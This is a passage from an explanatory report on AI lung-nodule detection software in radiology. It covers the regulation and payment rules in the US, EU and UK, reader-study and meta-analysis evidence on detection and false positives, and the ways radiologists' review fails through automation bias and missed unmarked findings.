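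The discussion paper would judge risk by the harm a wrong output could cause and by how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. Under this approach, the absence of a human reviewer would raise a product's risk without ruling the product out.

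According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper also asks whether AI that carries out several steps by itself, with fewer opportunities for human review, needs extra evaluation. It asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Harrison.ai had proposed a similar trade, but here the FDA would still review the product first.

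None of this has changed the rules. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and that it leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments.

Companies are presenting even their more ambitious products as aids to radiologists. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced that its report-drafting software had received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which is given to promising devices but does not authorize their sale. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company says that the radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report.

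### Europe's device rules and the AI Act

In the European Union, nodule software must meet the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for diagnosis is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent organization called a notified body must assess it before sale. As in the United States, the manufacturer states the intended purpose, and the assessment covers only that purpose.

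The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment, so nodule detectors generally qualify. Under Article 14, the manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

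These articles do not require a radiologist to look at every scan. Oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only when a system identifies people by their biometric data. An AI first reader with good monitoring and a way to stop it might satisfy Article 14, though its manufacturer would still need a notified body to accept that intended purpose.

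The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. For AI in products such as medical devices, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation is the main EU-wide control on how manufacturers may offer nodule software.

### Hospitals, professional bodies and screening programmes

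American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must meet federal conditions, including one on radiology reports. The rule, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Condition of participation*, requires the "radiologist or other practitioner" who performs the service to sign the reports of his or her interpretations. This implies that a person interprets the scan, though not necessarily a radiologist.

Professional bodies have pressed for a stronger role for radiologists. In 2020 the ACR and the RSNA told the FDA that AI working without radiologist oversight was not yet safe, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI* (2020). In later testimony on generative AI, the ACR said that the risk from software that drafts reports is reduced, but only partly, if a radiologist looks at the original images and can correct and approve everything the software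 has written.

In 2026 the ACR's council approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. It describes how imaging facilities can use AI safely. The parameter is not a law, but the ACR intends it to inform a future accreditation scheme, which would give hospitals a stronger reason to comply.

In Britain, the duty to review scans comes partly from radiation law. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require employers to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each medical exposure, including each CT scan. The regulations do not require that person to be a radiologist, and specially trained radiographers report some kinds of scan. In England's lung screening programme, however, radiologists report the scans, using nodule software as an aid.

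The United States has no single national screening service of this kind. The nearest equivalent is the set of conditions for screening coverage under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. CMS's *Lung Cancer Screening with Low Dose Computed Tomography (LDCT)* (2022) requires the "reading radiologist" to be certified, or eligible for certification, by the American Board of Radiology or an equivalent body. The facility must also use a standardised system, such as Lung-RADS, to identify, classify and report nodules. These conditions are the clearest American requirement for a radiologist, but they cover only screening scans that Medicare pays for.

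### What Medicare pays for

For other scans, Medicare's general payment rules apply. According to eCFR's *Conditions for payment*, Medicare pays for radiology services that a physician provides to an individual patient, and pays for an interpretation only if there is a written report for the patient's medical record. If software cleared a scan and no physician interpreted it, there would be no interpretation to bill for, so a hospital that saved the radiologist's time could also lose the fee that pays for it.

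Medicare does not pay separately for software that helps radiologists detect nodules. Looking for nodules is already part of reading a chest CT, so with a second billing code for the software, Medicare could pay twice for the same task. The physician Lauren Nicola gives this as a key reason in Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026). The hospital or radiology practice therefore has to cover the cost of the software from its existing income, or recover it by reading more scans in the same time.

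## Do radiologists find more cancers when they review AI marks?

Radiologists probably find more cancers when they review AI marks, although most of the evidence concerns nodules. In tests, they find more nodules with the marks than without them, and a smaller group of studies suggests that they also find more cancers. Nobody has yet shown that fewer patients die as a result.

Finding more nodules does not always lead to finding more cancers, because most nodules are harmless. In a randomised trial in Seoul, the nodule detection rate was 52.9% with AI and 32.6% without, but doctors diagnosed no lung cancer in either group, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026). Even when more cancers are found, deaths may not fall, since earlier detection saves a life only if treatment works better at that stage than it would have later.

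### Deaths and missed cancers

*A Systematic Review of AI Performance in Lung Cancer Detection* notes that low-dose CT reduced deaths from lung cancer by 20% in the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a large American trial that began in 2002. Radiologists in that trial worked without today's AI, so the 20% reduction doesn't measure any benefit from the software.

Two registered trials may add evidence. Syfrah, a directory of clinical trials, lists one that randomly assigns 1,120 people to AI-assisted or conventional reading. Its outcomes include deaths, and it has about six years left to run. It looks too small to show whether radiologists find more cancers with AI. If 0.5% of participants had lung cancer, the rate that Geppert and colleagues assumed for screening, the two groups together would include only five or six cancers. The other trial has 7,294 participants, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's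 *Comparing AI vs Human Reading for Lung Cancer Screening*. Its main outcomes are accuracy for malignant nodules and the share of early-stage cancers that each method identifies.

Breast screening has better evidence. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of 105,934 women that counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. They are a useful measure because they include those that readers missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading of mammograms and 1.76 with the standard reading by two radiologists, which showed that AI support was no worse, within the margin the researchers had set. There appears to be no comparable result for lung CT.

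### The October 2026 meta-analysis

Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) made the most recent attempt to combine the nodule studies, in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*. They found seven studies, published between 2010 and 2022, in which radiologists read the same CT scans with and without AI. Radiologists' sensitivity for nodules was higher with AI in all seven studies, which together included 805 patients.

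Radiologists found 39% more of the nodules with AI than without it (sensitivity ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.79). But only three of the seven studies reported enough data to be included in this calculation, and their results were very different.

| Study | Type of software | Nodules found without AI | Nodules found with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2010 | Older | 73.6% | 85.7% | 1.16 | 12 points |
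| United States, 2012 | Older | 44% | 57% | 1.30 | 13 points |
| Japan, 2020 | Deep learning | 20.9% | 38% | 1.82 | 17 points |

I², the estimated share of variation between studies that reflects real differences rather than chance, was very high at 95%. Much of this variation comes from expressing the gain as a ratio. The Japanese readers, who had one and five years of experience, found so few nodules unaided that a gain of 17 percentage points nearly doubled their total. When Singh and colleagues pooled the differences instead, they got a gain of 14 points (11 to 18), and I² fell to 47%. The 14-point figure is better to remember, because a hospital whose radiologists already find 80% of nodules cannot find 39% more.

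The pooled studies also mixed older and newer software, which is a more serious problem. Two of the three tested older programs, which looked for features that engineers had largely chosen in advance instead of learning them from example scans. The pooled figure is therefore a poor estimate of how a product bought today would perform. A British study from 2022, which Singh and colleagues could not pool, is closer to current practice. It tested a deep-learning product with two chest radiologists who each had at least nine years of experience, and their sensitivity for nodules that needed action rose from 71.9% to 80.3%.

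The confidence interval is also doubtful. The pooled analysis covers 2,672 readings with AI and the same number without, and treats them all as independent, although they are not. More than half come from two Japanese radiologists looking at the same 743 nodules, and a nodule that is obvious to one will often be obvious to the other. A proper analysis would also pair each radiologist's readings of the same scan with and without AI, but none of the studies published the data needed to do this. Singh and colleagues expect their intervals are too narrow, and they call the findings exploratory.

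They did not pool false positives, which are places a radiologist wrongly reported as nodules. Five studies counted these, but four gave no measure of spread, and the studies defined and counted them differently. The number per scan rose with AI by 0.05 to 1.86 in four studies and fell slightly in the fifth. The largest increase was in the Japanese study, which added both readers' errors together.

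Whether radiologists use the software during or after their own reading seems to matter little for accuracy. In a Taiwanese study, six radiologists found 64% of nodules without the software, 82% with it as a second reader and 80% with it as a concurrent reader.

### The 340-scan reader study

In the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cormier and colleagues reported a newer and larger test, in *Deep Learning Model with Nodule Indexing Tailored to Early-Stage Lung Cancer Detection*. Sixteen American radiologists read 340 chest CTs with and without AI. Of the scans, 133 showed lung cancer, 61 showed benign nodules of at least 4 mm and 146 were normal.

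| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the localisation curve, cancers | 0.652 | 0.761 |
| Area under the localisation curve, all nodules | 0.734 | 0.830 |
| Sensitivity for nodules | 0.585 | 0.727 |
| Specificity | 0.918 | 0.913 |

In studies that report a localisation curve, radiologists mark each suspicious place on the scan and score how suspicious it is. The localisation analysis gives credit for a cancer only if the mark is in the right place. An ordinary accuracy analysis uses only the score for the whole scan. If a radiologist overlooks a cancer in the right lung but gives a high score to a harmless vessel in the left, the ordinary analysis counts the reading as correct because the scan does contain cancer.

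For a randomly chosen pair of scans, one with cancer and one without, the area under the curve is then the probability that the radiologist marks the cancer in the right place and scores it higher than anything on the other scan. With AI, the radiologists did this for about 76 of every 100 such pairs, up from 65. The confidence interval for the improvement in area runs from 0.067 to 0.152, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An area of 0.76 does not mean that the radiologists found 76% of the cancers.

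Only the first row of the table is about cancer. The rise in sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.73 is for detecting nodules, including benign ones. Yee, in *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT*, reports this rise as 24.3%, which is the relative change. The absolute change is 14 percentage points, about the same as in the meta-analysis.

The study included cancers that radiologists had missed in the NLST. Of the 91 scans with small cancers, 64 came from early rounds of that trial. In many of these, the researchers looked back at the spot where a tumour later appeared and could see a lesion. *AI Support Enhances Lung Nodule Detection*, a trade summary of the paper, reports that the software marked a substantial proportion of the missed cancers and that more of the 16 radiologists found them with its help. This is probably the best evidence that AI marks can lead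 to earlier cancer diagnosis, but it does not show that earlier diagnosis would have changed those patients' outcomes.

The software alone found 80.4% of the nodules, more than the radiologists found with its help, and made 1.37 false marks per scan. The radiologists must therefore have rejected some correct marks, and the trade summary confirms that they rejected marks on some cancers, especially ones with an unusual shape.

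The software's manufacturer, V5med, sponsored the study. The FDA's (2025) clearance documents for V5med Lung AI describe a test with 340 scans, 16 radiologists and the same improvement for all nodules, from 0.734 to 0.830. V5med needed that result to sell the product in the United States. The test's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Clinical Evaluation of the V5-LU01 AI Software in Thoracic CT*, names the company, lists the funder type as industry, and gives the aim as "to prove" that radiologists do better with the software.

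This doesn't make the result wrong. Academic researchers at Virginia Tech and Georgetown took part, and the registration sets out the main measure. The design was also better than in many earlier studies. Half of the radiologists read each scan first with AI, the other half read it first without, and the two readings were at least a month apart. Together, these steps should have kept memory and practice from favouring the software. The choice of scans is a bigger concern.

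### Added cancers and added surveillance

Geppert and colleagues' 2024 review is a useful baseline because it covers only screening and excludes the older kind of software. It includes 11 studies of six products, with 19,770 people. When radiologists used AI, their sensitivity for cancer rose by 3 to 15 percentage points, but their specificity fell by 6 to 8 points.

Geppert and colleagues used two studies to calculate what such changes would mean for a million people screened, of whom 5,000 would have lung cancer. The two studies led to very different results.

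| | Korean screening programme | American reader study |
|---|---|---|
| Change in sensitivity for cancer | +3 points | +15 points |
| Change in specificity | −8 points | −6 points |
| Additional cancers found | 150 | 750 |
| Additional people without cancer sent for follow-up | 79,600 | 59,700 |
| Additional people followed up per additional cancer | About 530 | About 80 |
| Share of positive results that are cancer | Falls from 5% to 3% | Falls from 3% to 2% |

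The less favourable figures come from real practice. Radiologists in the Korean programme read the scans of 1,821 people before their hospitals introduced the software and 4,666 afterwards. This comparison also has weaknesses, because the people, the radiologists and some of the hospitals differed between the two periods.

It also measures the harm far more precisely than the benefit. At a cancer rate of 0.5%, the group from before the software would contain about nine cancers. Missing one would change sensitivity by 11 points, so a 3-point difference could easily be chance. The same group would contain about 1,800 people without cancer, so an 8-point fall in specificity is much less likely to be chance, though something other than the software may have contributed to it.

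The nearly unchanged specificity in the 340-scan study is unusual by comparison. If specificity also fell by only half a point in screening, about 5,000 more people per million would need follow-up, rather than 60,000 or more. Another recent product reduced specificity more. Kim, Engbersen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted lung nodule detection on computed tomography*, tested DeepHealth's software with 14 radiologists and 300 scans. Sensitivity for nodules rose from 54.7% to 70.0%, much as in the V5med study, but specificity fell from 83.5% to 77.4%. They call this "non-inferior", meaning that the loss stayed within a limit set for the test. In a million people screened, a loss of that size would still send about 61,000 more people without cancer for follow-up.

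One reason for the extra follow-up is that radiologists put more people into the higher Lung-RADS categories when they use AI. Geppert and colleagues found three studies that measured this, in which the share of people in categories 3 and 4 rose from 53% to 66%, from 28.5% to 34.2% and from 50% to 55%. The researchers in these studies did not check whether the additional findings were cancer.

### Who gains most

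Less experienced radiologists seem to gain more from AI, though the evidence is limited. Singh and colleagues estimate that AI raises junior readers' sensitivity for nodules by 17 percentage points, with a wide interval of 3 to 32 points. Their only figure for senior readers, a gain of 11 points, comes from the Taiwanese study. They warn against comparing the two figures because one study classed radiologists with five years of experience as junior and another classed them as senior. They also cite a more recent comparison in which AI raised detection by trainees from 64% to 77% but made little difference to senior radiologists. However, Schroeder and colleagues report benefits at all levels of experience.

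Software may help even a radiologist who finds more nodules than it does, because the two make different mistakes. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, a 2026 study of routine scans from 102 patients, two radiologists found 90% to 94% of the nodules and masses, and two commercial products found 80% to 89%. The radiologists had more trouble with ground-glass nodules, while the software had more trouble with central nodules, large masses and scans with many nodules. However, the slices were 5 mm thick, which is thicker than some products are designed to handle.

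AI marks did not make up for a lack of training in a British study that Geppert and colleagues reviewed. Two radiographers who had never reported chest CTs used AI to read 735 screening scans. They found 71% of the nodules that needed action, compared with 91% for experienced radiologists working without AI, and raised more false alarms.

Radiologists gain the most from AI marks on small nodules. Kim and colleagues found the biggest improvement for nodules of 4 to 6 mm, where the area under the localisation curve rose from 0.388 to 0.602. Singh and colleagues found that sensitivity rose 16 points for nodules up to about 5 mm and 14 points for those of about 6 to 10 mm. That two-point difference is too small to mean much, especially since one study's "small" group included every nodule of 3 mm or more.

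Much of this gain has little immediate effect on patients, because a solid nodule under 6 mm on a first screening scan doesn't bring the next scan forward. Gains for small cancers matter more. Yee reports that the improvement in the V5med study was greatest on screening scans, particularly for small nodules and for cancers under 10 mm.

### Why test results may not carry over

Cancer was present on 39% of the scans in the 340-scan study, nearly 80 times the 0.5% rate that Geppert and colleagues assume for screening. Researchers enrich test sets this way because, at the screening rate, they would need more than 26,000 scans to include 133 cancers, and no radiologist would read that many scans twice.

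Enriching a test set with difficult nodules can inflate the benefit of AI. Suppose AI raises detection of difficult nodules from 40% to 60% and of easy ones from 90% to 92%. Overall detection then rises by nearly 15 percentage points in a test set where 70% of nodules are difficult, but by less than 6 points in a clinic where 20% are. The V5med registration called for most nodules to be 20 mm or smaller because that was "where we expect the major impact of this software to be". It also excluded scans with excessive motion blur or more than seven nodules, which hospitals still have to read.

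Enrichment also changes how radiologists read scans. A radiologist who finds something on every second scan soon expects to, and may look harder or report doubtful spots more readily than on an ordinary list, where nearly every scan is free of cancer.

Being tested can also change how radiologists read scans. In a reader study, they know that someone will score their answers, that their only task is to find nodules and that no patient will suffer from a mistake. They can also see from the marks on the screen when they are using AI. They may give each mark more thought than they could on a busy day, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. But they may also search more carefully without AI, which would hide some of the benefit. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Geppert and colleagues rated all 11 studies they reviewed at high risk of bias, partly because of these effects of testing.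 Eight were laboratory reader studies.

Results from working hospitals avoid these problems but often lack a comparison. *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that in a pilot at six European hospitals, doctors found early lung cancer in 1.6% of the patients the software flagged. We can't tell from that percentage alone how many of those cancers radiologists would have reported without the software.

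### What extra follow-up does to patients

For most people, extra follow-up means a period of worry and another low-dose CT after three or six months. A Danish screening trial that Singh and colleagues cite linked false-positive results to psychological and social harm, and another study linked them to higher medical spending. The additional scans also take up scanner and radiologist time.

In a feasibility study for the NLST, 7% of people with a false-positive CT went on to have an invasive procedure. At that rate, the 59,700 to 79,600 additional people in Geppert and colleagues' estimate would have roughly 4,200 to 5,600 unnecessary procedures per million people screened, compared with 150 to 750 additional cancers found. This estimate of procedures is probably too high, because the feasibility study predates Lung-RADS and doctors today would rescan many of these people instead. Even a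 much lower rate would matter, because a needle biopsy can collapse the lung.

Assessing the nodules already found more accurately might remove some of this burden. Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands developed software that estimates a nodule's cancer risk. In a test based on cancers diagnosed within a year, it classed 68.1% of benign cases as low risk, compared with 47.4% for the PanCan formula, according to AuntMinnie's *DL algorithm estimates lung nodule cancer risk, reduces false positives*. It therefore produced 39.4% fewer false positives. Patients would benefit only if doctors trusted a low score enough to postpone the next scan.

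## When does the reviewer fail to correct the software?

Review fails when the radiologist repeats the software's mistake, overrules the software when it is right, or misses a disease the software is not designed to detect. Cancers the software does not mark are probably the greatest danger, because nothing on the screen directs the radiologist to them.

| Failure | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
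| Accepting a false mark | The radiologist reports a marked blood vessel as a nodule | Unnecessary scans or a biopsy |
| Dismissing a true mark | The radiologist takes a marked cancer for a scar and deletes the mark | Delayed diagnosis |
| Missing an unmarked nodule | The software marks nothing, and the radiologist searches less carefully | Delayed diagnosis |
| Overlooking another disease | The radiologist deals with four marks and misses an enlarged lymph node | That disease goes untreated |

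### How shared errors weaken a second check

Suppose 100 people have a cancer that is visible on CT. The software marks 80 of the cancers, and a radiologist reading alone would also find 80. The number they find together depends on how many of the same ones they miss.

| Overlap between their errors | Missed by the software | Also missed by the radiologist | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
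| None beyond chance | 20 | 4 | 96 |
| Partial | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Complete | 20 | 20 | 80 |

The radiologist is equally accurate in all three rows, but in the last row the review finds no additional cancers. The table also assumes that the radiologist accepts every correct mark, so real results would be somewhat worse.

Evidence from chest X-rays suggests that the overlap between what radiologists miss and what software misses can be small. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, radiologists had missed 8 of 65 nodules and masses, and the software found 7 of those 8.

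Pathologists examining lung tissue made the same errors as their software far more often. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software suggested a wrong diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the software, so only 12 readings changed from right to wrong when it was used. Most of the shared errors therefore came from difficult cases, not from trust in the software. If the same is true of lung CT, making radiologists more sceptical would prevent only a small part of the errors they share with the software.

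### Accepting a false mark

Automation bias can lead readers to defer to the software when it marks nothing, as well as when it marks a nodule. Researchers can measure this bias by deliberately giving readers wrong output. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with radiologists and chest CT. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, says that the controlled evidence comes from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology.

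The best-known experiment used mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 of them on BI-RADS, the breast-imaging counterpart of Lung-RADS, with a suggested category on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, gives the share they rated correctly:

| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
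| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences probably overstate the harm. They compare reading with wrong suggestions to reading with right ones, not to unaided reading, so they include any help the right suggestions gave. The suggestions also didn't come from real software. The researchers made the first 10 correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

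A later mammography experiment used subtler errors. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category without telling them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports that the radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of the altered cases and that the least experienced were the most susceptible. However, each experience level included only two radiologists.

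False marks on an image may be easier to resist than a wrong category. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested nine radiologists on 20 MR scans of brain arteries. On half of the scans, commercial software had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The three least experienced readers were certain that those places were normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. They recommended a follow-up MRI 9 times without the marks and 21 times with them. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

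Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) found in *Automation bias in action* that false marks even helped experienced readers. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancer-free mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The suspicion scores beside the marks may explain this. In one example, reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, three marks on a normal mammogram had scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the software and two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

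For lung CT, these results suggest that an experienced radiologist will usually reject a blood vessel that the software has marked as a nodule. A wrong cancer-risk score is harder to check against the image, which makes it more like the wrong category in the Dratsch experiment.

The closest experiment on lung CT used real software with its ordinary errors. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, 2024), 20 readers, mostly radiologists, assessed seven scans alone and could then revise their answers after seeing the software's output. Four of the scans had at least one false mark. The readers gave the correct follow-up advice in 94 of 140 assessments before seeing the output and in 100 afterwards. They corrected seven wrong answers and changed only one right answer to a wrong one.

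This is reassuring, but the test was easy in one respect, because the most suspicious nodule largely decides the follow-up and an extra false mark often doesn't change it. The software also marked at least one real nodule on every scan, so the experiment did not test how readers respond when the software marks nothing.

Accepting a mark can also burden a patient when the nodule is real but harmless. AuntMinnie reports that radiologists in the randomised trial in Seoul recommended a follow-up CT for 15.3% of people in the group read with AI and 7.4% in the group read without it, and that doctors had diagnosed no cancers after about seven months.

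### Dismissing a true mark

In the 340-scan reader study of lung CT, radiologists rejected correct marks on some cancers. Eye-tracking research on chest X-rays helps explain how this can happen. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine sorted missed nodules by how long the radiologist had looked at them. In about 30% of the errors the radiologist never looked at the nodule, in 25% they looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, and in the other 45% they looked for longer but still did not report it. A mark can direct the radiologist's eyes to the nodule, but in that last group it helps only if it also changes their judgement.

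Frequent false marks may make radiologists dismiss marks too quickly. If 0.5% of scans show cancer and the software marks 80% of cancers, it will mark one cancer in every 250 scans. If it also makes one false mark per scan, the radiologist must dismiss about 250 false marks for each marked cancer and also judge many harmless nodules.

There is little evidence that losing trust in the software leads readers to wrongly dismiss its findings on lung CT. In the Ewals experiment, half of the readers also saw nodule features, such as size and edge, that seemed to explain the software's risk estimates. Their trust fell during the test, partly because some noticed that similar nodules received different estimates. However, they revised their assessments about as often as the other readers.

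Most dismissals of software findings are probably right. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examined cases in which at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with software that looked for fractures on X-rays. The radiologists were right in 24 of the 27 cases where they rejected a fracture that the software had reported. A majority of seven is more reliable than one radiologist, so individual radiologists may be right less often.

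Fear of a lawsuit can discourage radiologists from dismissing a finding that the AI marked. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice case. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it.

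### Missing what the software left unmarked

On lung CT, the software fairly often leaves the most concerning nodule unmarked. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, radiologists reviewing scans of people with cancer said the software had marked that nodule in 89% of cases in an American reader study and 75% in a Japanese one. In the rest, the radiologist had to find it without a mark. In 4% of the American cases, the software marked other concerning findings instead, which could have drawn attention away from the most concerning nodule.

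Radiologists who search without software also miss many nodules. Rubin and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, tracked the eyes of 13 radiologists reading 40 chest CTs that contained 157 artificial 5 mm nodules. The researchers counted lung tissue as searched if it lay within about 3 cm of a point the radiologist looked at. On average, the radiologists searched 26.7% of the lung in 3 minutes and 16 seconds.

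The searched areas contained 55% to 91% of the nodules, depending on the radiologist. That is far more than a quarter, so radiologists probably noticed many nodules in their peripheral vision and then looked at them. They reported 47% to 82% of the nodules in the areas they searched, and 30% to 73% of all the nodules. Those who searched more of the lung tended to find more.

How a radiologist scrolls may matter too. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* describes a CT study by Drew and colleagues that distinguished "scanners", who search a whole slice before moving on, from "drillers", who keep their eyes on one quarter of the lung while scrolling through the stack. Drillers covered more of the lung and found more nodules, although they tended to have more experience with chest CT. A list of marks that moves the radiologist from spot to spot could interrupt drilling,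 especially in concurrent reading.

In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the software had failed to mark fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers also made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) with AI, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. That drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the whole loss of sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and taken the missing mark as evidence that it was harmless.

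In the earlier example of 100 cancers, the software missed 20. A radiologist with a sensitivity of 71% for those 20 would overlook about 6 of them, while one with a sensitivity of 39% would overlook about 12. The software could still help overall if the radiologist's sensitivity for the 80 cancers it marked rose by more than 8 percentage points, because that would outweigh the roughly 6.4 additional cancers missed.

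Cancers that the software fails to mark are much rarer in real screening than in that experiment, where they appeared on almost one mammogram in four. At a cancer rate of 0.5% and a software sensitivity of 80%, they would appear on one scan in 1,000, so a radiologist who read 20 screening scans a day would see one about every 50 working days. On almost all the days in between, a less careful search would have no visible consequences, so vigilance could easily decline. Many readers in the aneurysm experiment already assumed that the developers had made the software highly sensitive, and worried little about what it might miss.

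### Overlooking another disease

Concentrating on nodules can make a radiologist miss other things on the scan. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CTs for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last one. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 83% of the radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

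*Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five radiology studies of inattentional blindness. Some used findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass, rather than a gorilla, which radiologists have no reason to expect. The review also notes that finding one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice another, an effect known as satisfaction of search.

The gorilla experiment involved no AI, so its result came from the search for nodules alone. AI marks might strengthen the effect by keeping radiologists' attention on nodules. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested for a similar shift in attention on mammograms from 150 women. With AI, the 12 radiologists looked at lesions for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 and looked at less of the rest of the breast, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Their sensitivity for cancer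 did not fall, but the study did not test whether they would notice an unrelated disease.

Experience may help, as Kim, Schramm and colleagues observed that very experienced radiologists tended to search more carefully for further aneurysms after finding one. Findings from other types of scan may not apply to chest CT, however, because *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study on chest X-rays, concludes that responses to AI marks vary between types of scan.

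### Remedies and what they cost in time

Reading the scan before seeing the software's marks is the most direct remedy for missed nodules, because the absence of marks cannot influence the first search. It also takes the most time, because the reviewer has to check the marks after completing a full unaided search.

Deciding before seeing the AI's output does not completely remove automation bias. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, participants decided first, but wrong AI output still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students. Correct output raised accuracy by 13.4 points. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts showed automation bias in 7% of cases, and time pressure made their errors larger but not more common. The timing of the marks made little difference in the Taiwanese CT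 study, but that study did not analyze separately the scans on which the software was wrong.

Another remedy is to show how the software reached its result or how reliable that result is. In the six-radiologist mammography experiment, automation bias fell from 36.1% to about 17% when readers saw heatmaps of the image areas that had influenced the software. The readers seem to have used the heatmaps in their last session, though, so practice may explain some of the improvement. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes mammography software that indicates how far a reader can rely on each result. Researchers reported a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, but neither figure measures whether radiologists overrule the software more often when it is wrong.

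A general warning about the software may not be enough to make reviewers correct it. The *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* review cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. Heatmaps and reliability scores take time to read, and they don't help when the software displays nothing for a nodule.

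Training adds no time per scan once it is over. In the Ewals experiment, a short tutorial with three example scans raised readers' average score from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11 on a test of what the software could and could not do. Questioning readers during the tutorial did not significantly change how often they later used the software's advice. Every reader had some form of tutorial, so the experiment cannot show whether training prevents errors.

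Developers could also lower the software's threshold so that it marks more cancers. Experienced readers seem to handle the extra false marks fairly well, but checking them takes time. AuntMinnie reports that in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, the median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. The mammograms with more marks may also have been harder to read. The researchers want fewer missed cancers without more marks, which would require better software.

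Finally, hospitals could regularly test the software on their own scans with known outcomes. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends this. Her reason is that even experienced readers used to good results may not notice when an update makes the software worse. Testing doesn't make each scan take longer to read, but someone has to collect the test scans and confirm the diagnoses.

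### Loss of skill

Using the software for a long time might also make radiologists worse at finding nodules without it. The most relevant test so far is *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), in which three senior radiologists reread 980 chest CTs that they had originally reported before their hospital introduced AI.

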